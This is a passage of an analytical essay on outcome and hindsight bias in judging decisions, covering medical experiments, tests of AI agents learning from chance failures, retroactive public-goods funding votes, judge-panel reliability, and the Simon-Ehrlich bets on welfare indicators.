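Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, because the original sample of 20 students was small. They publicly registered their analysis plan beforehand, and each person saw one version. The doctor's decision to operate scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient himself had decided, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77. In the original study, these differences were 0.53 and 0.21. The designs differ too much for a close comparison, but participants in the replication had no earlier rating to repeat, which may explain part of the increase. Neither study included people who learned no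 outcome, so we can't tell whether the success raised ratings or the death lowered them.

Aiyer and colleagues also looked for beliefs that might explain the outcome bias. After a success, people held the decision-maker more responsible (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale) and were surer that most people would have made the same choice (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). In an exploratory analysis, only the belief about what others would do helped explain the bias, accounting for about 15% of it.

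These participants were much more willing than the students to say that outcomes should count. On average they rated the outcome's importance above 4 out of 5, and only 44 said that it probably or definitely should not count. Even those 44 rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success (0.64 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.21 to 1.08). Everyone answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying their ratings.

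### Specialists reviewing identical care

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect against the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that described the same care but made the injury permanent instead of temporary, or vice versa, while keeping it plausible. They randomly divided the versions into two sets and assigned reviewers to the sets without revealing the study's purpose. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

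Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the cases came from a long-running study of closed claims that relied on independent reviewers to assess substandard care. If severity influenced those reviewers in the same way, the study would have overestimated how often the worst injuries involved substandard care.

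Knowing the outcome doesn't always affect doctors' judgments so strongly. In a survey about malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome made little difference to whether primary-care doctors and specialists thought the patient should have been referred.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a result was. It affects the probability people assign to an outcome, whereas outcome bias affects how they rate the decision. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told participants how a scenario had ended and asked what probability people who didn't know the ending would give it. The participants' answers were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave.

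The heart operation shows how each bias could corrupt a later verdict, a judgement made after the outcome and used to resolve a forecast. Suppose a bet depends on whether a panel finds that operating was the right decision. The man can expect to live 10 more years without surgery, or 15 if he has surgery and survives it. Even if the panel ignores his pain, an operation with an 8% risk of death offers 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years on average. Surgery remains the better choice unless the risk of death is above one in three.

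The man dies. A panellist with hindsight bias feels that the danger was obvious and puts the risk at 40%. Surgery would then have offered only 0.6 × 15 = 9 years, so she votes that it was a mistake. Her only error is the probability. A panellist with outcome bias alone accepts that the risk was 8% and agrees that 13.8 years is more than 10, but still marks the decision down because the patient died. In either case, the person who recommended surgery can lose the bet despite having correctly put the risk of death at 8%.

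Showing the panel a dated note that puts the risk at 8% should help the first panellist, but it won't help the second, because Baron and Hershey's participants could see the 8% figure when they rated the decision.

Hindsight bias may also be partly reversible. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, asked the same people for probabilities several times, with and without instructions to use what they knew about the ending. People's probabilities fell when they were told to judge from foresight after being told to judge from hindsight.

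### When a bad result is good evidence

Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought that outcomes should count, and in ordinary life they are often right, because an evaluator seldom knows everything the decision-maker knew. If a surgeon's patient dies, the surgeon may have ignored a warning sign that was never recorded in the file. Baron and Hershey accept this argument and add that it is strongest when decision-makers have a motive to mislead evaluators about what they knew.

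Suppose, with invented figures, that a surgeon may or may not have checked that a patient was fit for an operation. The evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that he skipped the check. Patients die 8% of the time after a check and 32% of the time without one. If the patient dies:

probability that he skipped the check = (0.20 × 0.32) ÷ (0.20 × 0.32 + 0.80 × 0.08) = 0.50

The death should therefore raise the evaluator's suspicion from 20% to 50%. If the patient had lived, the suspicion should have fallen only to about 16%, because most patients live either way. An evaluator who reacts more strongly to deaths than to recoveries isn't necessarily biased.

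Now suppose the evaluator first reads the hospital's records, which make her 99% certain that the surgeon did the check. The same death then raises her suspicion from 1% to about 4%. If the records show for certain whether the surgeon did the check, the death should not change her opinion of the decision.

So the defence applies when the evaluator lacks some fact about what the decision-maker knew or did, and that fact changes the chance of a bad result. It can't justify rating a gamble on a fair roulette wheel by whether it won. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that participants in the medical experiments may have doubted that they had all the relevant facts. But the largest effect in the table is for the gambles, where participants had the least reason for such doubt.

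The anaesthetists' ratings are a harder case because a written summary can omit details of the care, so a permanent injury might be some evidence that the care was worse than it looked. But the injury would have to be strong evidence to justify a drop of 31 points, and the researchers had chosen injuries that were plausible results of the care described.

For forecasts of value, the defence of judging by outcomes weakens as advisers disclose more. If an adviser submits her probabilities, her reasons and the documents she used, a bad result can reveal little more about how well she reasoned. If she says only "choose A", an evaluator has almost nothing but results to go on.

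### Language models and chance failures

AI systems that give later verdicts, or learn from their own past advice, could make the same mistake. Many AI agents now write "lessons" after each task and read them before the next. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such lessons pass on chance results, using 11 current models and a protocol registered before the main run.

The experiment had 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task and two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In the main condition, the agent had used the tool with the better record, but it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

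Averaged over the models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. The log was the same in both conditions, and one more failure could not have made the better tool the worse choice. The lesson had almost no such effect after a lucky success with the worse tool, which models then chose 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

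Models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after a chance failure, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 27.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did so in the main comparison. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", which is how a careful human reviewer should treat it.

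The defence of outcomes applies to part of this result. In half of the settings, the log did not specify whether failures were independent, so a recent failure could have signalled a continuing fault. The effect there was about 18 percentage points, compared with 4 where the log specified that failures were independent. The smaller figure is the better estimate of clear error. Even where independence was not specified, though, the lesson gave the model no information beyond what was already in the log and the report of the previous run.

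Nakayashiki measured the next choice and did not ask models to rate the earlier decision, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI systems as evaluators. Research on hindsight bias is more direct evidence. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a 2024 test suite, counts a shift towards the true value as a sign of this bias. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues reran an experiment on legal responsibility in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023) and found a much larger hindsight effect in models than in people, but those models are now several generations old. Nakayashiki also cites 2026 work by Matsuura and co-authors, in which models changed their judgements after seeing a patient's complete clinical timeline.

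An organiser could test an AI evaluator for outcome bias by giving it the same case file in separate sessions, once with a good ending, once with a bad ending and once with no ending. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that such a comparison can reveal bias in a single decision by a model. The same test wouldn't work on a person, who would still remember the first ending when reading the second.

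### Keeping the outcome out of the rating

Telling evaluators to ignore the outcome is the simplest remedy, but it works poorly. Baron and Hershey's students had been told to judge the thinking, and many agreed that they should. In Nakayashiki's experiment, instructing models to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand reduced their average rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%, though the rate rose slightly for one model, Mistral Large 4. Using the same instructions for successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, lowered the average to 3.1%.

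Christian and Mazor found that such instructions can even backfire. They asked two older models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each model's answers with those of a copy that was not shown the person's race or gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its copy's by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. The gap rose to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing them, although the instructions did reduce some of its bias in favour of particular groups. The study did not test knowledge of outcomes, but it gives good reason to withhold information from a model instead of asking it to pretend not to know it.

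Recording the rating, with its probabilities and reasons, before the result exists is more reliable. The record guards against someone later remembering an 8% risk as 40%. It must include the rating itself, because a written probability alone did not prevent outcome bias in the medical experiments. The students who repeated their earlier answers offer some indirect support, since the new ending did not change the ratings they remembered. Recorded reasons may also help anyone who reviews the decision later. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and co-authors, who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for an evaluation.

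If nobody rated the decision at the time, the organiser can hide the outcome from those who rate it now. The raters should receive only documents that existed on the day of the decision, because later accounts tend to reveal the outcome. The choice of cases can reveal it too. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well, so a panel that reviews only policies that had inquiries can guess that each one ended badly. Choosing cases by random audit removes that clue.

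Hiding the outcome from a language model is harder when the case is old. A tester can delete the financial crash from a file about a trading decision in September 2008, but the model may have learned about the crash in training. *HindsightBench* (2026) proposes an audit for this leakage and applies it to 15 models. It cites earlier findings that models keep some of their advantage after testers remove the names from a case, and that trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by half on dates after their training data ended. A tester can avoid the problem by using decisions whose outcomes came after the model's training, or by collecting the model's ratings before the outcome is known.

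Blinding also hides outcomes that are legitimate evidence. An organiser can recover most of that evidence by asking evaluators to rate the decision without knowing the outcome, then revealing it and letting them revise their ratings. To revise, an evaluator would have to name a missing fact that the outcome suggests, such as a skipped check, and say how much more likely the outcome was if that fact were true. "The patient died" would not be enough. Both ratings stay on record, so anyone can see how much each evaluator's rating changed after learning the outcome.

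Somebody still has to know the outcome to say how good it was. The organiser can give this task to different people, who see the result but not the forecasts or the ratings of the decision. The evidence for this remedy is weaker. In their second experiment, Baron and Hershey asked participants how desirable each possible result would be, such as living ten more years with pain. When a doctor had decided to operate, participants who knew the outcome shifted these values in a way that made a successful decision look better and a failed one look worse. The researchers did not find this shift when the patient had decided, in the cases about medical tests, or in the gambles. But having different people value the outcome and rate the decision takes little effort, and it also prevents someone who has already called a decision foolish from undervaluing its results to match. This matters particularly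 when AI systems are trained on feedback given after the results are known, since one person's reaction to a result may otherwise be used as both the value of the outcome and the grade for the decision.

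## Do people agree on the value of what has already happened?

People who value an outcome without seeing the forecasts can still disagree. If they disagree widely, the result of a bet depends on who is on the panel, as it would with Hanson's teams of historians.

Supporters of *retroactive funding*, in which a funder pays for public goods such as free software once they have proved useful, hope that people agree more easily on value after the event. Investors can pay for the work beforehand in return for a share of the later award. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2021 that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". P2P Foundation's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* reproduces the passage, in which he also accepts that people often disagree about past usefulness, but expects ordinary voting to judge it reasonably well.

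Resolving a forecast by a later verdict relies on Buterin's claim that people agree more about results than about prospects. If they disagree just as much about results, the later verdict is only another opinion. A bet also requires a stronger claim than Buterin's, because agreement could be higher after the event and still be too low to settle the bet.

### Voting on past work

The largest test comes from Optimism, which runs a network for processing Ethereum transactions cheaply. Optimism gave its OP tokens to projects that had already helped it or Ethereum, and had a group of voters decide how much each project deserved. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes how Optimism changed the voting rule after the first round, in which each extra vote for the same project used up more of a voter's allotment than the one before.

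| Round | What voters judged | Rule | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2023) | Any of 195 projects | Mean | Fairly even, with a spike at the top |
| 3 (2023) | Any of 643 projects | Median, with at least 17 votes | Top 1% received about 6 times the median |
| 4 (2024) | Which measures of impact to reward | Median | Steep: top projects 500,000 OP, median 13,000 |
| 5 (2024) | 20–30 projects in one assigned category | Median | Flattest: top project 235,000 OP, median 93,000 |

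Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) reports that round 2 payouts differed little between projects with extremely high impact and those with moderate impact. Voters used different criteria and debated whether to count expected future benefits, which would have turned their judgments back into forecasts.

Individual votes show that voters disagreed widely about the projects' value, even though the payouts were fairly flat. In *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*, Cervone (2024) analysed 21,813 votes from round 3 and found 33 projects that had each received at least two votes of zero and at least two of 500,000 OP or more. Immunefi, a platform that pays people for finding security flaws, received six zeros and seven votes of at least 500,000 OP. Its median vote was 130,000 OP, but would have been 165,000 with one fewer zero, so a single voter out of 52 reduced its payout by about a fifth.

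A median protects the result from a single extreme vote. If three people vote 0, 1 and 5,000,000, the median is 1. But it also discards information about how strongly people feel. In round 3, voters could skip projects, so those who mildly liked a project reduced its award by voting for a small amount instead of skipping it. Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 18 of them above 25,000 OP, but 31 small votes and a zero pulled its median down. Aestus Relay received 22 votes and had a higher median, because few people gave it small amounts.

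Other rules have different faults. dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues point out in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* that a mean preserves more information but is easier to manipulate. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) recommends a more elaborate rule, moving phantoms, partly because it discourages strategic voting. A better rule can stop voters from exaggerating, but they may still honestly disagree.

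The 17-vote minimum also led applicants who feared missing it to lobby voters, some of whom complained of a popularity contest, according to *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024). If a public vote resolves a bet, the people with money at stake are likely to lobby voters too.

In round 4, voters chose which measures of impact to reward, and a formula turned their choices into payouts. They found this much easier and generally thought the top projects received fair rewards. But the large differences in payouts are weak evidence that voters agreed on how much better the best projects were. Some projects scored orders of magnitude higher than others on the chosen measures, so the formula produced differences that nobody had judged directly.

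### Experts and other voters

Optimism used round 5 to test whether experts vote differently. It randomly assigned each of 111 voters to one of three categories of technical project. Twenty-nine of the 84 regular voters counted as experts based on their software records, and Optimism invited another 27 experts as guests.

Cervone found in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that experts agreed on the top projects but disagreed on how much money those projects deserved. Non-experts agreed less on the top projects and spread the money more evenly. The top project, the Ethereum software go-ethereum, received 235,000 OP and would have received 146,000 OP more if only experts had voted.

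Experts and non-experts differed least on research and development, where payouts were also the most even across projects. Cervone suggests that even experts may have struggled to tell these projects apart. Much of the value of research depends on what people later do with it, so voters in this category were probably still forecasting.

After seeing both allocations, about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts' version. The figure comes from notes by Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, which analyses data on software projects. He gave them in a discussion of its *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. The result suggests that non-experts can recognise a better valuation than their own, though some may have deferred to the experts.

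### Ranking and measuring

Open Source Observer concludes from these rounds that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable, but bad at judging how much more valuable it is. The experts' votes in round 5 fit this conclusion. However, it is an interpretation of votes and feedback, and nobody ran a controlled test. One reader also asked whether much data supported each lesson.

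Voters could also give the parts of a project more in total than they would give the whole. Cervone said, from memory, that many voters gave 1–2% of the pool to any project with some impact and hesitated to give even the best more than 10%. A small project might therefore receive a median of 1–2% and a large one 3–5%, so a large project that applied as five small ones could expect 5–10% in total. Some teams received more after splitting their work. Nethermind received 248,000 OP in round 3 and 438,000 for two applications in round 5, while the award to Protocol Guild, a single large project, fell from 663,000 to 223,000.

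If a panel values five parts of a project at more than the whole, its numbers depend on how the work is divided. An organiser who wants to resolve forecasts of amounts has to fix the units of work before forecasting starts. It is safer to ask the panel which of two outcomes was better.

Even rankings can reflect how visible a project is. In round 6, Cervone's organisation received 88,000 OP for its published analyses and 36,000 OP for the data system, which it considered a much larger technical effort. *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* (Cervone, 2024) attributes the gap to voters' preference for visible work. Cervone is not a neutral judge of his own organisation's funding, and a project that took more effort isn't necessarily more valuable. But voters can't reward a benefit they haven't noticed, and hindsight helps them only with effects that someone has traced to the project that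 caused them.

### Did paying for results work?

Even complete agreement among the voters wouldn't show that retroactive funding leads people to do better work. Open Source Observer wrote in late 2024 that it did not yet have data to show this. Cervone, in *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, found that funded projects had gained developers since round 3, even compared with similar projects that had never received the money. But voters had chosen projects they thought successful, and those might have grown faster without the money.

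In 2025 Optimism asked voters to choose between complete formulas for measuring impact. Many found the formulas too abstract and picked the one that most benefited their favourite projects, according to Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*. Optimism then ended these votes and left the formulas to Open Source Observer. Optimism also cut the programme's next budgets to 3.65 million and 1.35 million OP. Its *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* attributes the cuts to the programme's "unclear" return.

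There have been no new rounds in 2026. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) suspended the programme for at least 12 months and announced a plan to find other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP reserved for it. In June, Optimism's *Governance Update #12* paused the voters' assembly indefinitely. Optimism attributes these decisions mainly to its turn towards business customers, and the assembly's pause also to low and falling participation. The decisions are therefore not evidence that people cannot agree about past value, but they leave the question from 2024 open.

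### Five judges and 18 small projects

A much smaller experiment shows more closely how individual judges reason. In March 2023 Scott Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets set up an *impact market* for projects related to forecasting. Investors funded 18 projects in exchange for shares in them. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander, valued each project in dollars, and the organisers offered to buy each project at the median of its five valuations.

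Astral Codex Ten reports that investors spent $33,220 on projects that the judges valued at between $21,125 and $31,125. The higher figure reflects the organisers' decision to raise their offers for two projects they especially liked. Only one project made its investors a profit at median prices, but three did with the raised offers.

The shortfall is larger after accounting for the shares some founders kept, since the $33,220 did not buy the projects outright. At the prices investors paid, all 18 projects together would have been worth about $45,000, and the judges' total was 47–69% of that. Alexander had announced beforehand that he would spend between $20,000 and $40,000, so investors were forecasting his payouts, and some may have meant their money as a donation. The shortfall therefore doesn't prove that investors misjudged the projects' value.

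The one project that was profitable at its median price was a series of workshops at the University of Maryland on rationality and effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good). An investor had bought all of it for $300, and the judges' median valuation was $7,500. The founder had expected about 10 students and got 60. Alexander supposed that the workshops ran for three years and 5% of students became committed to the movement. After subtracting those who would have joined anyway, he estimated about four new members, one of whom might pledge a tenth of a lifetime's income and another take up a useful career. This suggested that the workshops might be worth $100,000, but he did not trust the result, and most judges chose between $5,000 and $10,000. Everyone could observe that 60 students came, but that number did not determine a value, and the rest of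 Alexander's calculation consisted of forecasts and judged counterfactuals.

The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's project, a market in the impact of investigative journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch, whom the organisers had chosen as a judge because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the other four judges had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median for Mehta's project was $1,000. The mean was at least $10,000, even counting the other four recommendations as zero, so using the mean instead of the median would raise the payout at least tenfold.

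Mehta had not finished the project, so the judges had to value what it might become. Abramovitch thought it would end up worth either a lot or nothing. Suppose everyone agreed that success would be worth $1 million. A judge who gave success a 5% chance would value the project at $50,000, and one who gave it a 0.1% chance would value the project at $1,000. Their whole disagreement could then be about probability, and later events could help to resolve it.

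Alexander recognised this and gave Mehta and his main investor a choice. They could take the $1,000 now, or wait until the project ended and receive nothing if it failed and up to $10,000 if it succeeded. Waiting would pay more on average if the chance of the full $10,000 was above 10%. The rules for a bet could similarly postpone the verdict on any project whose main results have not yet appeared.

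Austin Chen of Manifold, one of the judges, wrote in *Austin's Scores* that someone could persuade him to change any of his dollar values by a factor of two in either direction, and that he was somewhat more confident in his ranking. He also felt that his valuations leaned towards the money and time spent on a project more than what it had achieved. There are signs of disagreement about the ranking too, since he thought three projects accounted for almost all the value and the Maryland workshops were not among them.

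In 2024 Manifund launched a larger market with more than 50 proposals, in which five funders were to consider awarding prizes a year later. A funder that would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of success was to pay $40,000 if it succeeded. The award therefore depends on how likely success was beforehand as well as on the result. If the funder recorded the $20,000 but later decided that success had been 80% likely, it would pay only $25,000. The launch announcement did not commit the funders to scoring the same projects separately, so the prizes alone would not show how far they agreed.

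### How large a panel?

The *inter-rater correlation*, r, measures agreement between judges. It is the correlation between two judges' scores for the same set of projects, averaged over pairs of judges. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all judges share and an error specific to that judge. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, r is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from the shared part.

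This limits how well anyone can forecast a single judge. If r is 0.3, even forecasts based on exact knowledge of the shared part would correlate with that judge's scores at only √0.3, or about 0.55. To do better, a forecaster would have to predict the judge's personal quirks, which is a different skill from judging value.

Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the shared variance at r and divides the error variance, 1 − r, by k. The reliability of the average is the shared variance as a fraction of the total:

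reliability = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For five judges and an r of 0.3, this is 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.68. The averages of two such panels from the same pool would have that correlation with each other. A perfect forecaster's correlation with either average would be the square root of that, about 0.83.

The table shows how this affects a bet on which of two randomly chosen projects a panel will score higher, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the forecaster knows the shared part exactly.

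| Judges | Reliability if r = 0.3 | Perfect forecaster wins | Reliability if r = 0.6 | Perfect forecaster wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 68% | 0.60 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 81% | 0.88 | 89% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.97 | 94% |

With five judges and a correlation between judges (r) of 0.3, even a perfect forecaster loses nearly one bet in five. An organiser would need 21 such judges to reach a reliability of 0.9, but only six if r were 0.6. Raising r with clearer instructions may therefore take less effort than adding judges.

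Judges with a high r can still disagree on amounts. If one judge's values are always double another's, their correlation is 1. The judges can also share a bias, such as a preference for famous projects, which averaging can't remove. The formula also fails if judges fall into blocs. Cervone identified three distinct blocs among the round 4 voters in *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*. Adding more voters from one bloc would make the average more stable without bringing it closer to what a mixed panel would decide.

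The available data give only a rough idea of r for real panels. The public records for round 3 show how many votes each project received but not who cast them, and voters chose which projects to vote on. The five judges in the 2023 market scored the same projects, but there were only 18. With that many projects, a correlation of 0.3 between two judges' scores would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. One valuation of $50,000 could also dominate the calculation, so an analyst should use ranks.

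### Before and after

None of these programmes tested Buterin's premise directly. A direct test would have the same judges rate the same projects before and after the results, so that r could be compared. In the 2023 market, the early valuations came mostly from investors and the later ones from judges. Chen recalled that when he first read the applications, he thought one eventual success was too geeky and another was close to a scam. The results evidently changed his mind, but one judge's memories can't show whether the five judges came to agree more.

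Hindsight probably does raise agreement, mainly because it settles whether a project delivered anything. Chen found that much of his judging depended on whether people had done what they promised. Agreement about which projects failed can raise r substantially on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all projects fail and every judge scores those at 0. The successes have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between judges on the successes is only 0.3. The correlation over all projects is then about 0.77, because the judges agree on which projects failed, even though they still disagree widely about how good the successes were.

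A test of the premise should therefore also report r for the successful projects alone. It should include a second group of judges who rate the projects only afterwards, because people who have already given a rating tend to repeat it. Even a clear rise in r would need careful interpretation, because judges would also agree more if they all overrated whatever succeeded. But if r for the successful projects were no higher than it had been for the same projects beforehand, a later panel would be a good way to settle which plans worked, but not which of two working plans was worth more.

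## By whose values, and at what date, should the outcome be judged?

People who disagree about which results matter may never get as far as choosing a panel. In 1995 Paul Ehrlich, who had lost the 1980 bet on metal prices, and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Julian Simon 15 new bets of $1,000 each, which Econlib reprints. They predicted, among other things, that by 2004 the world would have a warmer climate, fewer species, less rice and wheat grown per person, less firewood per person in developing countries, more AIDS deaths and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

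Simon had claimed in a newspaper that year that every measure of material and environmental welfare was improving, but he turned the offer down, mainly because he thought the 15 indicators did not measure human welfare. *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* (Collins, 2011) quotes him as saying he would happily bet that athletes would perform better on average at the next Olympics, but that Ehrlich's offer was like a bet on the condition of the track, the weather or the officials. Simon suggested life expectancy, illness, food supply, fish consumption including farmed fish, and deaths from skin cancer as better indicators.

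Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes their counts in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*:

| Data up to | Ehrlich and Schneider win | Simon wins | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Latest available | 9 | 3 | 3 |

AIDS deaths show why the date mattered. They rose steeply over the decade, as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted, but then fell steeply.

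Simon would have won on nearly all of his own indicators. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 a decade later and 72.6 by 2018. Fish consumption per person rose by 7% in the first decade and another 17% by 2015. He would have lost only on skin cancer, which became slightly more common after adjusting for age.

On the original list, Ehrlich and Schneider lead Simon by nine to three. Desrochers and colleagues add that two more trends clearly favour Simon, but even if he took both from his opponents, they would still lead by seven to five. Their conclusion that events "largely validated" Simon's optimism therefore depends on discounting indicators they consider badly measured or irrelevant, and on counting Simon's own.

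Some of that discounting is easy to defend. Caplan points out that rich people burn almost no firewood, so a fall in firewood per person may be a sign of progress. An Econlib reader calculated that the world grew 93.2 kg of rice per person in 2002–2004, down from 96.5 kg ten years earlier, and 93.6 kg of wheat, down from 100.1 kg. Ehrlich would have won on both crops, even though the food supply in calories per person had risen.

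Other indicators are harder to dismiss. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), which a friend of Ehrlich's wrote after his death in March, argues that clean air, a stable climate and biodiversity contribute greatly to welfare although nobody buys or sells them. This is mostly a claim about causes, so researchers can test it. The gap in wealth raises a disagreement about values that we can't settle with statistics. Caplan asks why the bet wasn't about the income of the poorest tenth. Someone who values equality for its own sake would reply that a wider gap is bad even if the poorest are better off.

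Collins agrees with Simon that people will probably keep getting richer, but objects that conditions matter too, just as athletes who are already improving would improve more on a better track. Life expectancy rose by 2.6 years in the first decade, but it might have risen by three with cleaner air. Simon's indicators would have tested whether life was improving, and Ehrlich's whether certain conditions were deteriorating, so both men could have won. Because neither bet included a counterfactual, neither would have shown whether population growth left people better off than they would otherwise have been.

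Caplan argues that a bet is informative because both sides agree beforehand that its measure counts. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from scoring either list now, because only one side ever accepted each list.

### When the measure itself is wrong

A fixed measure is a quantity named in advance to stand for the value of the outcome. It lets anyone resolve a forecast by looking up a number, but that number may be a poor guide to what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a serious case in American healthcare. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose which patients should receive extra help with complex needs, and its use affected millions of people. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need.

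Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm could have caused this harm even if it had forecast cost perfectly. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but a health system spends $10,000 a year on one and $6,000 on the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor. An algorithm predicts both figures exactly, while a nurse says the patients have equal needs. If cost is the measure of need, the algorithm has a perfect record and the nurse is wrong. Adding thousands of similar patients would make the algorithm's lead look more certain.

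Waiting does not reveal that an outcome is a poor measure of value. A researcher can test a surrogate, such as first-year employment, by waiting for the late outcome it is meant to predict. But the cost of care has the same fault as a measure of need in year ten as in year one. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had direct signs of uncontrolled illness, which nearly everyone would accept as a better measure of need than spending. Ehrlich and Simon had no better measure that both would accept.

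Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is appealing because it sums up a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. An organiser choosing a quantity to resolve a bet would want the same qualities, and so could easily make the same mistake. One precaution is to collect a more direct measure for a random sample of cases and check whether it ranks the options in the same order.

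A panel judging the outcome later can consider things that no fixed measure includes. For instance, it could notice that a patient's care was cheap because she couldn't get an appointment. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's values as well as the facts, and the judges may disagree as widely as the voters on past software projects did. If Simon and Ehrlich had agreed to use a panel, they would probably have argued about who should sit on it, since ecologists and economists could look at the same 15 graphs in 2004 and reach opposite verdicts.

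### The person who lives with the result

When a decision mainly affects one person, it seems natural to ask her how it turned out, because she knows more about her own life than any panel does. But her answer depends on what the organiser asks and when.

People's memories of an experience can differ from what they reported during it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues showed this in 1993 by asking volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds. The other added 30 seconds in which the water became slightly warmer but still hurt. When the volunteers had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one, although it involved more pain in total. A forecast that the short trial would be less unpleasant would be right if the organiser added up the pain at each moment, but wrong if she asked which trial people would rather repeat.

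People also adapt to conditions they had dreaded. In 2005 Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues had kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people report their moods on handheld devices at random moments over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, though the healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much unhappier. Adaptation is not always so complete. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used long-running German and British surveys to show that people who became disabled reported lasting falls in life satisfaction.

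An adviser who forecasts that an illness will ruin someone's life may be wrong about how that person will feel from day to day. But good moods don't show that the person has lost nothing of value, since a patient can be cheerful most days and still be willing to give up a great deal to have working kidneys.

Researchers often ask about regret instead. In the most widely used questionnaire, the Decision Regret Scale, people rate how far they agree with five statements, such as that it was the right decision and that they would make the same choice again. According to *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, the scale mainly measures feelings about the option and its outcome, and to a lesser extent how the person decided, though it seems close to what is needed to settle a bet on two treatments. The same article cites studies in which regret grew over time, so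 the date affects the answer here too.

*Decision regret related to urinary diversion choices after cystectomy* reports that among 112 people with bladder cancer, regret had a correlation of −0.59 with quality of life, which suggests that results matter. Regret correlated more strongly (0.71) with decisional conflict, meaning how torn or uncertain people felt about the choice. These correlations don't show what causes regret, since an unhappy patient may remember the choice as harder than it was. But if regret measured only how well the treatment had worked, we would not expect such a close link with conflict.

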